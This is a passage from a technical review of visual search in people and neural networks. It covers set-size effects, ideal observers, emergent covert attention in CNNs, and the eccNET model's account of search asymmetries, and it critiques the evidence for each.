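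Eckstein designed the experiment to remove other causes of set-size effects. Every display had 12 ellipses on a circle around the fixation point, and black boxes marked the ones that could be the target. Set size was the number of boxes, so the spacing and eccentricity of the items stayed the same across set sizes. On each trial, two displays appeared for 100 ms each, too briefly for eye movements, and the observer judged which one contained the target. The observers were Eckstein and two other people. He adjusted the contrast and orientation differences until each person was about 95% correct in feature search with 12 items, then used the same differences in the conjunction task.

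All three observers were less accurate in conjunction search, and their accuracy fell more steeply with set size. The noise model fitted each person's results in all three tasks with two adjustable numbers, the d-primes for contrast and orientation. Eckstein compared it with a serial model in which the observer inspects *k* of the *n* items perfectly and guesses if the target is not among them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

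The best value of *k* was 4 for every observer. The formula then predicts 100% correct with four items, 83% with six and 67% with 12. The observers did worse than predicted with four items and better with 12, and a statistical test rejected the serial model for all three observers. Eckstein also fitted a hybrid of the two models. In its best fits, observers processed 11 or 12 items in the 100 ms, so the serial part explained almost nothing.

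This is strong evidence against one simple serial model, but it comes from only three people. Eckstein did not test Guided Search, and he acknowledges that letter search and some other complex tasks show larger set-size effects than noise predicts. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* reports such a case. In that study, noise models predict slopes of 0.20 to 0.35, and a limited-capacity model predicts a slope of 1. Earlier experiments on judging orientation had found slopes of 0.23 and 0.37, but the study reports a slope of 1.1 for patterns made of randomly oriented elements.

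### The Bayesian ideal observer

The lowest error rate that noise allows provides a benchmark for both people and networks. A Bayesian ideal observer knows exactly how the displays are generated, including the noise, and uses everything in the image to choose the more probable answer. In the example above, it calculates how much more likely each reading *x*ᵢ is to come from a target than from a distractor, and weights the result by the probability *π*ᵢ that a target, if there is one, is at that location. It answers "present" if

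$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \, e^{\,d'x_i - d'^2/2} > 1$$

With one item and a d-prime of 2.5, the ideal observer reports a target when the reading exceeds 1.25. With eight equally likely locations, each weight is 1/8. If one reading stands out and the others are too low to matter, that reading has to exceed 1.25 + ln(8)/2.5, or about 2.08. The ideal observer therefore needs stronger evidence in a larger display, and it still makes more errors.

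Training can bring a CNN close to this limit. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) simulated a camera sensor whose only noise was the random variation in the number of photons reaching each pixel. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, from random weights to report whether a faint pattern was present. They did this separately for each pattern at each contrast, using 300,000 noisy images each time.

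Sensitivity here is the inverse of the contrast needed for a d-prime of 1.5. On average, the network's sensitivity was 3% below the ideal observer's for striped patterns and 6% below it for faces. The network also matched the ideal observer when the pattern could appear in any of several places, so location uncertainty reduced sensitivity by about as much for both. For dense, irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network.

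Networks other than CNNs can also perform near-optimally after training. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, found near-optimal performance in generic networks on nine common perceptual tasks. A network that has learned a noisy search task well should therefore show a set-size effect, because even the best possible observer shows one.

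### Attention effects without an attention mechanism

Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) tested this idea in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*. Covert attention is the selection of places or features without moving the eyes. Psychologists usually attribute its benefits to a spotlight that improves processing at one place, or to a limited resource that people divide among places. Srivastava and colleagues trained CNNs only to detect a target as accurately as possible. The networks had no attention mechanism, no built-in limit on resources and no feedback connections.

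The study compared the networks with people and with a Bayesian ideal observer on three tasks: visual search with different set sizes, Posner cueing, and contextual cueing. In Posner cueing, a box or arrow indicates where the target is likely to be. In contextual cueing, certain arrangements of distractors recur and predict the target's location. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports data from 18 people for each task.

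Like people, the network was less accurate in the search task when there were more distractors. In the other two tasks, it benefited from valid cues and familiar layouts by amounts comparable to those in people. UC Santa Barbara's summary of the study, *New Current Biology paper by Sudhanshu Srivastava finds emergent human-like covert attention* (2024), describes reducing the number of distractors as, in effect, giving a cue to fewer locations. On this view, all three tasks measure how much an observer gains from knowing where a target may be.

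The ideal observer shows how a cue can help without improving vision at the cued location. Suppose there are two locations, d-prime is 2 at each, and the target appears at the cued one 80% of the time. The weights in the formula above become 0.8 and 0.2, so a reading from the uncued location must be higher by ln(4)/2, or about 0.7, to count as equally strong evidence. A simple version of this rule uses a criterion of 1.0 at the cued location and 1.7 at the other. The hit rate is then 85% for targets at the cued location and 68% for targets at the uncued one, a cueing effect of 17 points even though d-prime is the same at both. Overall accuracy is only slightly higher, at about 81%, compared with 80% for the best single criterion applied to both locations.

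Srivastava and colleagues found that the cueing and context effects also held for discrimination tasks and reaction-time measures, and did not change when they made the network smaller. They treat the last result as evidence against a limited resource, because a smaller network would presumably have less of it to share. This test is not decisive, because a convolutional layer applies every filter at every position. Removing filters therefore makes the description of each item poorer without making the items compete for the remaining filters.

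The CNN's cueing and context effects extended to cues it had not seen in training, whereas an ideal observer must be given the statistics of the task in advance. According to Srivastava's thesis, the CNN also fitted the human results better than the ideal observer did across the three tasks. The set-size effect alone is not evidence for the CNN over simpler models, since the noisy observer and the ideal observer both show one.

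### The units behind the cueing effect

A behavioural match does not show how the network uses the cue. To study this, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein analysed ten trained networks of 180,000 units each in *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025). They could record all 1.8 million units, which is impossible with the neurons in a brain.

*How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025), a commentary on the study, describes a task in which the network had to detect a tilted line on the left or right of an image. A box also appeared on one side as a cue, and when the line was present, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The box and the line were in the same image because a feedforward network has no memory to store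 an earlier cue.

In the early layers, separate units responded to the target and to the cue, each at its own place in the image. Units that responded to both appeared mostly in the first fully connected layer, where information from the two sides comes together. Srivastava and colleagues identified four ways in which the cue affected the network's sensitivity to the target:

- Some units added up the evidence from both locations and gave more weight to the cued one, much as the ideal observer does.
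- "Location-opponent" units became more active for a target or cue on one side and less active for one on the other.
- Mixed units added the two locations together for one kind of signal and set them against each other for the other kind.
- The cue also interacted with the step that sets negative values to zero.

A small example shows how the last of these can work. Suppose a unit starts at −2, a target adds 2 and a distractor adds 1. Neither total is above zero, so the unit outputs 0 for both. If a cue adds another 2, the outputs become 2 for the target and 1 for the distractor. The cue makes the unit more sensitive to the target, although no part of the network was designed to do this.

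Srivastava and colleagues then looked for the same kinds of cell in recordings from mice that Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022) had made for *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct attention. The mice, with their heads held still, watched a striped patch on each side and licked a spout when one of the patches tilted. The patch that appeared first served as the cue. The animals' d-prime was 1.64 with a cue and 1.36 without one.

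Wang and colleagues found that, across 311 neurons, the cue raised average activity for the cued location and caused little or no suppression for the other. The reanalysis found individual cells that the cue inhibited, as well as location-opponent cells and cells that added up both locations. Both results can be true because an average can hide a minority of cells that behave differently. The reanalysis did not find one of the network's mixed types in the mice, a type that added up targets across locations but responded in opposite ways to cues at the two locations. UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types* suggests that biological constraints may rule this type out.

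The researchers therefore used the network to find cell types missed in earlier analyses. This does not show that mice and networks solve the task in the same way. The mice saw the cue before the change, and on cued trials the change always occurred at the cued patch, whereas the network saw the cue and target together, and the cue was correct 80% of the time. Finding a cell type also does not show how much it contributes to the animal's better performance.

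### What learned associations leave out

Chapman and Denison attribute the network's cueing effect to statistical learning. Targets usually appeared inside the box during training, so units came to respond to the combination of target and box. When the target appeared outside the box, those units helped little and accuracy fell. Such learning may help explain the behaviour of animals after long training, or human performance in contextual cueing.

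They doubt that it explains human attention in general, because people can redirect their attention without any training. Someone who learns that their taxi is red can immediately look out for red cars. Better decisions also cannot explain some effects of attention in people. In some experiments, a second cue after the display identifies with certainty which location to report. The first cue is useless for the decision, yet people still do better at the location it indicated and worse elsewhere. Using the first cue would not help a CNN trained on this task, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. In people, attention must therefore affect what the visual system registers, not only how the observer weighs it afterwards.

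*A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) reports a later experiment from Eckstein's laboratory that is relevant to flexibility. People heard spoken cues such as "attend left", which were correct 80% of the time. For the network, a pretrained language model converted the phrases into lists of numbers, and further layers combined these with a CNN's features. Hit rates were 10.2 percentage points higher after valid cues than after invalid ones in people, and 9.8 points higher in the network. In both, direct phrases had larger effects than indirect ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock".

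The match is close, and it extends the earlier result from boxes to language. But the experiment does not fully answer Chapman and Denison's objection, because the network still learned from training trials how the phrases predicted the target's location, whereas people could follow the instruction from the start.

### Conjunction search as a sharper test

Many models predict that accuracy falls with set size, so the extra difficulty of conjunctions is more informative. Besides VGG-16, Soni and colleagues tested a five-layer CNN trained only on the search tasks and a Bayesian ideal observer that worked directly on the pixels. They compared these with three models that start from assumed readings for each item: the noisy observer from Eckstein's 1998 study, a noisy observer with limited capacity, and a version of Guided Search.

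The trained CNN's set-size effects resembled those of the models with unlimited capacity, as VGG-16's did. The models separated more clearly in how much accuracy they lost between feature and conjunction search. From the smallest loss to the largest, the order was:

1. the ideal observer
2. the fully trained CNN
3. VGG-16
4. the noisy observer with separate features
5. the noisy observer with limited capacity

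Training on the task brought the CNN closer to the ideal observer than pretraining did. A likely reason is that neither the trained CNN nor the ideal observer has to average two separately measured features. When the target and a distractor differ only in luminance, an observer that works on pixels can compare the item with both possibilities and ignore variation that would look the same under either. The noisy observer includes the uninformative feature in its average, which accounts for the factor of √2.

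Eckstein's three observers lost about that much accuracy on conjunctions. If most people do, a fully trained CNN is too good at conjunctions to match them, and more training on the task makes it less like people in this respect. The evidence is indirect, because Soni and colleagues compared models with one another and Eckstein's observers saw different displays. Testing people and the trained CNN on the same feature and conjunction displays would show whether the gap is real.

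### An agent with real response times

The networks described so far take a fixed amount of time to answer. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, tested a system whose response time can vary. Psychlab is a simulated psychology laboratory that the AI company DeepMind built inside a three-dimensional video game. The player stands in front of a virtual monitor, starts each trial by looking at a red cross, and responds by turning its gaze. People can do the same experiments with a mouse.

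The artificial player was UNREAL, an agent that learned by trial and error from rewards. A CNN processed its 84-by-84-pixel view, and a recurrent component carried information from one step of the game to the next. UNREAL received a reward of 1 for every correct trial. Since each session lasted a fixed number of steps, quick responses left time for more trials and rewards.

Leibo and colleagues measured response time as the number of game steps on three search tasks. The human times were flat for orientation and colour and rose linearly with set size for conjunctions, as in the classic experiments. UNREAL's times were flat for all three, and it was almost always correct after training. The human data came from a single observer, one of the paper's authors, but the pattern is so well established that this matters little. The length of a game step relative to human time is arbitrary, so only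 the shapes of the curves are comparable.

The result shows that giving a network time does not make it search like a person. Its convolutional filters process all locations at once, and a clear display contains everything the agent needs from the start, so waiting would only reduce its rewards. Leibo and colleagues ask why evolution did not produce this apparently better solution, and whether serial search reflects something fundamental about neural computation.

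UNREAL may also have been unable to use extra time well. It never rose above chance in a task where it had to judge the overall direction of moving dots, some of which moved at random. An observer does well at this task by combining information over time. If the search displays had been noisy, UNREAL might have made more errors instead of taking longer.

### Why noise in the image matters

After training, a standard CNN gives the same output every time it receives the same image. People respond less consistently because their neural activity fluctuates even when the stimulus is constant. The noisy-observer model represents this fluctuation as noise, which a CNN lacks unless researchers add it to the network's units or to the image.

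In a noise-free display, red bars of the same size differ only in position. A fully trained network can learn features that separate them from green bars by a wide margin, and adding green bars creates no new opportunity for error. This probably explains why Nicholson and Prinz's networks were almost always near perfect at every set size when trained only on noise-free search displays. It would also explain UNREAL's accuracy.

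The size of the effect depends strongly on the amount of noise. With a d-prime of 2.5 for each item and the best criterion for each set size, the noisy observer loses 11 percentage points of accuracy between one item and eight. Halving the noise doubles d-prime to 5. With the same set sizes and the same way of combining items, accuracy then falls by only one point, from 99.4% to 98.4%.

The noise can also be in the items themselves. In Skaza and colleagues' experiment, targets were tilted by 15 degrees on average and distractors by 7, with a standard deviation of 3.5 degrees for each. Even an observer who measured every angle perfectly would have a d-prime of only 8/3.5, or about 2.3. About 13% of targets were tilted by less than 11 degrees, the midpoint between the two averages, and about 13% of distractors were tilted by more. No amount of training could teach a network to avoid all the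 resulting errors.

Researchers who add noise to the images therefore decide, within limits, how large a trained network's set-size effect will be. Srivastava's thesis reports that its results held at several noise levels, which makes it less likely that they depended on one convenient choice. Still, the slope of a network's accuracy means little until researchers compare it with an ideal observer's on the same images. If the network loses as much accuracy as the ideal observer when items are added, it is using the available information as well as possible, but if it loses more, it has a further limitation in its features or in how it combines them.

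## Reaction times computed from simulated eye movements

When a network simulates eye movements, researchers can count the fixations, or pauses of the gaze, before it reaches the target and convert that count into a search time in milliseconds. This time varies with the display.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues took this approach in *Visual Search Asymmetry* (NeurIPS 2021) with eccNET, a model that extends the earlier and simpler IVSN (Invariant Visual Search Network). They asked whether a network trained only to name objects in photographs would show the same search asymmetries as people.

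### IVSN, the earlier model

In *Finding any Waldo with zero-shot invariant and efficient visual search* (2018), Zhang, Feng and colleagues built IVSN on a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. The same network processes a picture of the target and a picture of the scene to search. It keeps 512 numbers from the target picture, one for each feature map at the end of the convolutional layers. It uses these numbers as a filter on the scene, multiplying each one by the value of the matching feature map at each position and adding up the products. The sum tends to be high where the scene contains the target's features. Zhang and colleagues call the grid of sums an attention map.

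The simulated gaze goes to the highest point on the map. If the target is not there, the program sets the map to zero around that point and moves the gaze to the next highest, so the gaze never returns to a place it has visited. An "oracle" ends the search by comparing each fixation with the target's known position, so IVSN never has to recognise the target.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same images to IVSN and to people whose eye movements they recorded, with 15 people in each of three tasks. The target usually looked different in the search image. Someone who had just seen one sheep, for example, might have to find another sheep at a different angle. The averages were:

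| Task | Fixations, people | Fixations, IVSN | Search time, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate objects in a circle | 2.6 | 2.8 | 640 ms |
| Photographs | 6.2 | 8.3 | 1,867 ms |
| *Where's Waldo?* drawings | 21.1 | 29.0 | 6,051 ms |

Visiting the six objects in random order would take 3.5 fixations on average, so both people and IVSN did better than chance. With random weights in place of the trained ones, Zhang and colleagues found that the model did no better than chance, which shows that the learned features guide the search. The comparison is a little too favourable to people in the harder tasks. People ran out of time on 16% of the photographs and 27% of the drawings, and their averages presumably leave out those failures, whereas IVSN always reaches the target.

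Similar averages can hide large differences between individual images. *Finding any Waldo* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, reports that the number of fixations on each six-object display had a correlation of 0.31 when the same person saw a display twice, 0.21 between two people, and only 0.03 between IVSN and a person. Many displays that were easy for people were hard for the model, and vice versa. In the other two tasks, the correlation between IVSN and people was small but statistically significant.

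IVSN also made longer eye movements than people did, averaging 16.8 degrees in the photographs compared with 7.6 degrees for people. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but IVSN processes the whole image at the same resolution, so distance does not affect where it looks next.

### Blurring away from the centre of gaze

eccNET, named after eccentricity, adds this loss of sharpness. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, each of which normally summarises blocks of 2 by 2 values. In eccNET, the blocks become wider with distance from the current fixation. The width *r* of a block is

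$$r = \begin{cases} \left\lfloor \eta\gamma\left(\dfrac{d}{\eta} - \delta\right) + 2.5 \right\rfloor & \text{if } d/\eta > \delta \\[2ex] 2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*d* is the distance from the fixation, measured in positions on the layer's map, and *η* is the number of positions per degree of visual angle, so *d*/*η* is the distance in degrees. *δ* is the radius of the sharp central region. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. *γ* controls how quickly the blocks widen, and Gupta and colleagues based its values on measurements from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. *γ* is 0 in the first two pooling layers, where the width stays at 2, and 0.14, 0.32 and 0.64 in the last three.

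The published block widths imply that *δ* is about 4.3 degrees. In the last pooling layer, *η* is about 0.94, so a position 10 steps from the fixation is 10.7 degrees away. The formula gives a block width of 0.94 × 0.64 × (10.7 − 4.3) + 2.5 ≈ 6.3 there, which rounds down to 6. This block is three times as wide as one at the centre of gaze, so it averages together details that remain separate at the centre.

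The sharp region moves with the gaze, so eccNET computes a new attention map after every fixation, whereas IVSN uses one map throughout the search. Gupta and colleagues changed VGG-16's pooling layers but did not retrain the network, keeping the weights it had learned with the original layers.

### Choosing the next fixation

eccNET compares the target with the search image at three depths of the network instead of one. At each depth, it takes the target's features just after a pooling layer and slides them over the search image's features from just before that layer. If *φᵗ* and *φˢ* are the features of the target and the search image, the value of the attention map at position *x* is

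$$A(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{u} \varphi^{t}_{c}(u)\;\varphi^{s}_{c}(x+u)$$

The sum runs over all feature maps *c* and all positions *u* within the target. IVSN multiplies and adds in the same way.

The values in the three maps differ greatly in size. eccNET rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them, giving each a weight proportional to its highest value before rescaling:

$$A_{\text{total}} = \sum_{l} w_l\,\frac{A_l - \min A_l}{\max A_l - \min A_l} \qquad\qquad w_l = \frac{\max A_l}{\sum_k \max A_k}$$

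Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Visual Search Asymmetry*, work through this calculation for two places in one display:

| | Highest raw value | Weight | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 415,261 | 0.696 | 0.982 | 0.858 |
| Map 2 | 164,618 | 0.276 | 0.802 | 0.992 |
| Map 3 | 17,118 | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0.752 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.92 | 0.89 |

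The first place has the higher total, so the gaze would go there before the second. Adding the raw values would have reversed the order, with 565,328 for the first place and 569,455 for the second. How the maps are combined can therefore change the order of fixations.

The rest of the procedure is the same as in IVSN. The gaze starts at the centre of the display, goes to the highest point on the map, never returns to a place it has visited, and stops when the oracle signals that it has reached the target. Gupta and colleagues tested the model only on displays that contained a target.

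### From fixations to milliseconds

The classic experiments on search asymmetry measured key presses, not eye movements. To compare eccNET with them, Gupta and colleagues ran a separate experiment that recorded both. Twenty-two people looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls in displays of 42 or 80 letters. A straight line fitted the relation between reaction time and the number of fixations *N* well, with a correlation of 0.95:

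$$\text{RT} = 252.36\,N + 376.27 \text{ ms}$$

Gupta and colleagues interpret 252 ms as the time for one eye movement and the fixation that follows, and 376 ms as the time to press the key. A search with two fixations then takes 881 ms, and one with six takes 1,890 ms. They used the same two constants in all six experiments.

The formula also gives the slope for an unguided search. If the gaze visits the items in random order without repeats, each extra item adds half a fixation on average, or about 126 ms, as in the one-at-a-time model. In the Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz data, the slope for finding a 2 among 5s was 43 ms per item, about a third as steep. To match that slope, a model could make only one extra fixation for every six added items, so it would need either good guidance or the ability to judge several items at once.

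The assumption that a fixation takes the same time in every task is only roughly right. In the IVSN experiments, search time divided by the number of fixations was 246 ms for the six objects, 301 ms for photographs and 287 ms for the Waldo drawings. An error of this size would change eccNET's slopes by up to about a fifth, which is too little to make a flat curve steep.

The key-press constant causes a larger problem in easy searches. eccNET needs at least one fixation to land on the target, so its shortest possible reaction time is 629 ms. People can often answer without looking directly at the target, and Treisman and Gelade's observers took only 422 to 446 ms to respond to a single letter. Gupta and colleagues also fitted the line to displays with at least 42 letters, whereas the asymmetry experiments used between 1 and 32 items. The reaction times computed for the shortest searches therefore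 rely most on extrapolation.

### Six asymmetries

Gupta and colleagues took the human results from earlier publications and gave eccNET displays of the same design, with 30 or 36 displays for each condition and set size:

| Experiment | Easier search for people | Harder search for people | Set sizes | Same direction in eccNET? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curvature | Curve among straight lines | Straight line among curves | 8, 16, 32 | Yes |
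| 2. Lighting | Disc shaded top to bottom among discs shaded bottom to top | Disc shaded left to right among discs shaded right to left | 1, 6, 12 | Yes |
| 3. Crossings | Shape without a crossing among crosses | Cross among shapes without a crossing | 3, 6, 9 | Yes |
| 4. Letters | T among Ls | L among Ts | 3, 6, 9 | Yes |
| 5. Bars, uniform distractors | Tilted bar among vertical bars | Vertical bar among tilted bars | 1, 4, 8, 12 | No |
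| 6. Bars, mixed distractors | Vertical bar among bars at many angles | Tilted bar among bars at many angles | 1, 4, 8, 12 | Yes |

In the curvature experiment, adding items made almost no difference to people's reaction times when they looked for a curve among straight lines. When they looked for a straight line among curves, their times rose with every increase in set size. eccNET matched both patterns, although its times in milliseconds were different.

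To compare all the experiments on one scale, Gupta and colleagues calculated an asymmetry index from the search slopes:

$$\text{asymmetry index} = \frac{H - E}{H + E}$$

*H* is the slope of the search that people find harder, and *E* is the slope of the easier one. An index of 0 means the slopes are equal, and a negative index means the model's slope is steeper for the search that people find easier. Zhang (2021), in a talk also called *Visual Search Asymmetry*, reported an average index of about 0.6 for people and 0.5 for eccNET. *H* is four times *E* at an index of 0.6 and three times *E* at 0.5.

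The index does not depend on the conversion to milliseconds. If the two slopes are *h* and *e* in fixations per item, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{252h - 252e}{252h + 252e} = \frac{h - e}{h + e}$$

The main result therefore doesn't depend on eccNET's reaction times. Errors in the formula don't affect it, but a good index is also no evidence that the model's times are right. Nor does the index measure how hard the searches are. Slopes of 4 and 1 ms per item give the same index, 0.6, as slopes of 400 and 100.

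Six experiments are a small sample. If a model's asymmetries went in random directions, at least five of the six would match people's about 11% of the time. The size of eccNET's average index makes a chance match less likely. However, the published human results had no error bars, so Gupta and colleagues could not test whether the remaining differences between eccNET and people were larger than the noise.

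The researchers also repeated the search for a T among Ls while recording people's eye movements. On these displays and on the images from the IVSN study, eccNET approximated both the number of fixations and their order in individual trials. Its eye movements were closer in length to human ones than IVSN's were. These results support the model with evidence about what happens during the search, which the asymmetry index cannot provide.

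### How multiplying features can produce an asymmetry

Swapping the target and the distractors changes the result, even though the two items are equally similar either way. The attention map is computed by multiplying two sets of features, which gives a higher value when the features match, but also when the responses are strong.

Suppose a network describes each item with two numbers, one for edges and one for curvature. A straight line is (2, 0) and a curve is (2, 2). An item's value on the map is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the target's. When the target is the curve, its value is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8 and each straight line's is 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4, so the gaze goes directly to the curve, however many lines there are. When the target is the straight line, its value is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 and each curve's is 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4. Because all the values are equal, the gaze visits the items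 in an arbitrary order, and each extra item adds 126 ms to the reaction time.

A measure that ignored response strength would give no asymmetry here. For instance, the cosine of the angle between the two descriptions is 0.71 whichever item is the target. eccNET uses hundreds of features at several depths, so this example shows only one way its asymmetries could arise. The example fits an old idea in psychology that the presence of a feature is easier to detect than its absence. It also suggests why training could matter, since training determines which items produce strong responses.

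### Baselines and ablations

Gupta and colleagues tested simpler models with the same oracle, ban on return visits and conversion to milliseconds. A random gaze had an index near zero, as expected, and so did a model that followed only conspicuousness, without any information about the target. A model that compared the raw pixels of the target and the search image also failed to reproduce the human pattern. IVSN did better than all three but worse than eccNET. Learned features therefore help but are not enough to produce eccNET's result.

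They then removed parts of eccNET. When they kept only the deepest of its three attention maps, the average index fell to 0.084, meaning the harder slope was only about 1.2 times the easier one. This large drop makes sense for these displays, because curvature, shading and the crossing of two lines are simple properties that earlier layers may describe better than the last layers, whose features must stay stable when an object turns or changes size.

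The index also fell when they restored VGG-16's original pooling, and they concluded that the loss of sharpness away from the gaze is essential to the asymmetries. But this test changed two things at once, because the original layers also keep the largest value in each block, whereas eccNET's layers take the average. Testing a version that averages over blocks of constant size would show which change matters.

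The size of the displays adds to this doubt. Those in the lighting experiment were 6.6 degrees across, so even their corners were only 4.7 degrees from the centre, and the block widths do not start to increase until about 5 degrees. If the model received the displays at their stated size, all its blocks had the standard width when it computed its first fixation. The blurring can then hardly explain the asymmetry for lighting, although it could matter more in the larger displays with letters and crosses.

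When ResNet152, a much deeper CNN, replaced VGG-16, the model's search asymmetry had the same direction as in humans in four of the six experiments. Gupta and colleagues took this to imply that search asymmetry is a general effect in deep networks. The evidence for that is weak, since chance alone would produce at least four matches out of six about a third of the time.

### Changing the training images

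Gupta and colleagues suspected that the asymmetries come from the training photographs. Light in natural scenes usually comes from above, so a network trained on photographs is exposed to more objects shaded from top to bottom than from side to side. To test this, they rotated every ImageNet photograph 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that light from above came from the left, and retrained the network from random weights.

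The lighting asymmetry reversed in the network trained on rotated photographs, which found the disc shaded from left to right more easily. The difference in time between the two searches was about as large as before. Poor training does not explain the reversal. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported in the first version of *Visual Search Asymmetry* that this network named 66.7% of test images correctly, compared with 72% for the standard one.

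This is strong evidence that the training images determine which way this effect goes in the network, because rotation changes only the directions in the images, not the objects, the colours or the amount of detail.

The lighting experiment tests an unusual kind of asymmetry. In the other five experiments, the easy and hard searches use the same items, or at least the same kinds of item, with the target and distractors swapped. In the lighting experiment, people compare top with bottom lighting in one search and left with right lighting in the other. The result therefore shows that the network discriminates better along the direction in which light usually falls, but not why swapping a target and a distractor should matter.

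Training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, removed the lighting asymmetry. This result is harder to interpret because the network also took much longer to find the target in both searches. A network whose features are useless for a display will search it nearly at random, and a random search has no asymmetry. Training on digits may therefore have removed the network's ability to guide the gaze, along with any bias about lighting.

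Gupta and colleagues also distorted the ImageNet photographs as a fisheye lens would, so that they contained fewer straight lines and more curves. After training on these images, the network found a straight line among curves more easily than a curve among straight lines, the opposite of what people do. The other asymmetries kept their direction. This makes the result more convincing, because a general loss of quality would probably have affected several experiments.

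Common features seem to have different effects in the two cases. The network did better along the lighting direction it had seen more often, but in the curvature experiment it did better when the target was the rarer shape and the distractors were the common one. These findings are compatible because the lighting experiment compares two directions, while the curvature experiment swaps the target and distractors. Together they show that familiar things are not always easier to find.

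Other changes to the training images had less clear effects. Adding vertical and horizontal lines to the photographs should have strengthened the usual curvature asymmetry, but the test only showed that its direction stayed the same. Training on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, reversed some asymmetries but not others, as did training on a rotated version. Gupta and colleagues conclude that both the training images and the architecture affect the asymmetries. The statistics of the images explain two of the six cases fairly well, but the other four remain unresolved.

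### Why the times do not match

eccNET's reaction times were close to human ones in some experiments, such as the one with crosses, and clearly different in others, such as the one with Ts and Ls. The mismatch with letters is notable because a search for a T among Ls also supplied the two constants of the conversion formula. An error in the formula is therefore an unlikely explanation for all of it. The model may need a different number of fixations than people do.

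Gupta and colleagues give several reasons for the differences. People forget where they have looked and sometimes return to the same place. They use the context of a scene and have to recognise each item they look at. They may look at the target, look away and come back before they respond, whereas eccNET stops the first time it fixates the target. The length of a fixation can also vary with the difficulty of the task, the size of the screen and the person.

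Zhang and colleagues tested how IVSN's perfect memory for where it has already looked affects its number of fixations. In each task, they used 7 of their 15 observers to estimate how often people return to a place, and let the model's gaze return equally often. The model's number of fixations then came closer to that of the other eight observers in all three tasks. Perfect memory therefore explains some of the difference between the model and people, but the effect was small. It should be smaller still in the asymmetry experiments, where most searches need only a few fixations.

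### The oracle and the missing "absent" trials

The oracle leaves out the time needed to recognize each item, which may explain much of a human search slope. In eccNET, every fixation takes 252 ms, whether the item in view is easy or hard to tell apart from the target, so a harder search takes longer only if the model fixates more wrong locations. People also need more time to reject a distractor that closely resembles the target, and Duncan and Humphreys's account predicts slower search for such displays. If eccNET matches a human slope, it may be making too many fixations, which offset the missing recognition time.

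One test suggests the oracle does not make the search itself much easier. Zhang and colleagues replaced it in IVSN with a simple recognition step. This step compared VGG-16's output for the fixated patch with its output for the target and ended the search if the two were close enough. Performance was slightly but not significantly lower. The recognition step took no time, so the test showed only whether the model could recognise the target, not how long recognition takes. The targets were also mostly whole objects, which VGG-16 had been trained to recognise, rather than bars that differ by 20 degrees.

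People sometimes looked straight at the target in the photographs and Waldo drawings but kept searching. eccNET cannot make this or any other error, so harder searches can only increase its reaction time, whereas people also miss more targets as displays grow.

The lack of displays without a target is a more serious gap. The human experiments included them, but eccNET has no way to answer "absent". The simplest addition would be to let it visit every item and then give up. Each added item would then cost a full fixation, which can be compared with the human slopes:

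| Search without a target | Human slope (ms per item) | eccNET, if it visited every item |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | −1 | 252 |
| Colour and orientation | 26 | 252 |
| 2 among 5s | 95 | 252 |

The prediction is far too steep in every case, and it is the same for searches that people find effortless and searches they find hard. A better rule would need to end the search early when nothing on the attention map resembles the target. That is difficult for eccNET because it rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the highest point is always 1, whether it marks a target or only the distractor most like it. The values before rescaling might help distinguish these cases, but they depend on the target, so the model would have to learn a separate threshold for each search.

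Kieras and Meyer's simulated observer handles both kinds of trial, but they specify by hand how visible each property is, whereas eccNET takes pixels as input.

### The tilted bar

eccNET failed in only one experiment, which tested the best-known asymmetry, between tilted and vertical bars. It found the vertical bar more easily, which is the opposite of what people do. Gupta and colleagues point out that the human effect was very small in the data they used, so the failure may be less serious than it looks.

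The sixth experiment used the same two targets, but with distractors at many different angles. Both people and eccNET found the vertical bar more easily in this experiment. The direction of the human asymmetry thus depends on the distractors, whereas eccNET found the vertical bar more easily in both experiments. Its success in the sixth experiment may therefore come from a general advantage for vertical bars. The score of five out of six includes this success, even though eccNET does not reproduce the way the human asymmetry changes with the distractors.

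Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model lacks bottom-up conspicuousness, as Põder suggested of another CNN-based model. In the supplement, they added a second map that gives high values to rare responses. A response that occurs at a proportion *p* of all positions contributes −log *p*. A single tilted bar produces responses that occur almost nowhere else in the display, so it stands out even before the model compares it with the target.

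With this addition, the model reproduced the human direction for uniform distractors, and its reaction times were generally closer to human times. But Gupta and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give the new map. They sorted the searches into three groups, in which conspicuousness determined none, half or all of the choice of the first fixation. Both searches with uniform bars went into the last group. Of the two searches with mixed bars, the one with a tilted target went into the second group and the one with a vertical target went into the last.

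Using different settings for the two searches being compared can by itself create an asymmetry, so the improved model provides weaker evidence on mixed distractors than the original. For uniform distractors, both searches had the same setting, so the result supports the idea that conspicuousness was missing from the original model. A fair test would fix the weight in advance, or have the model derive it from the display, and then apply it to new searches.

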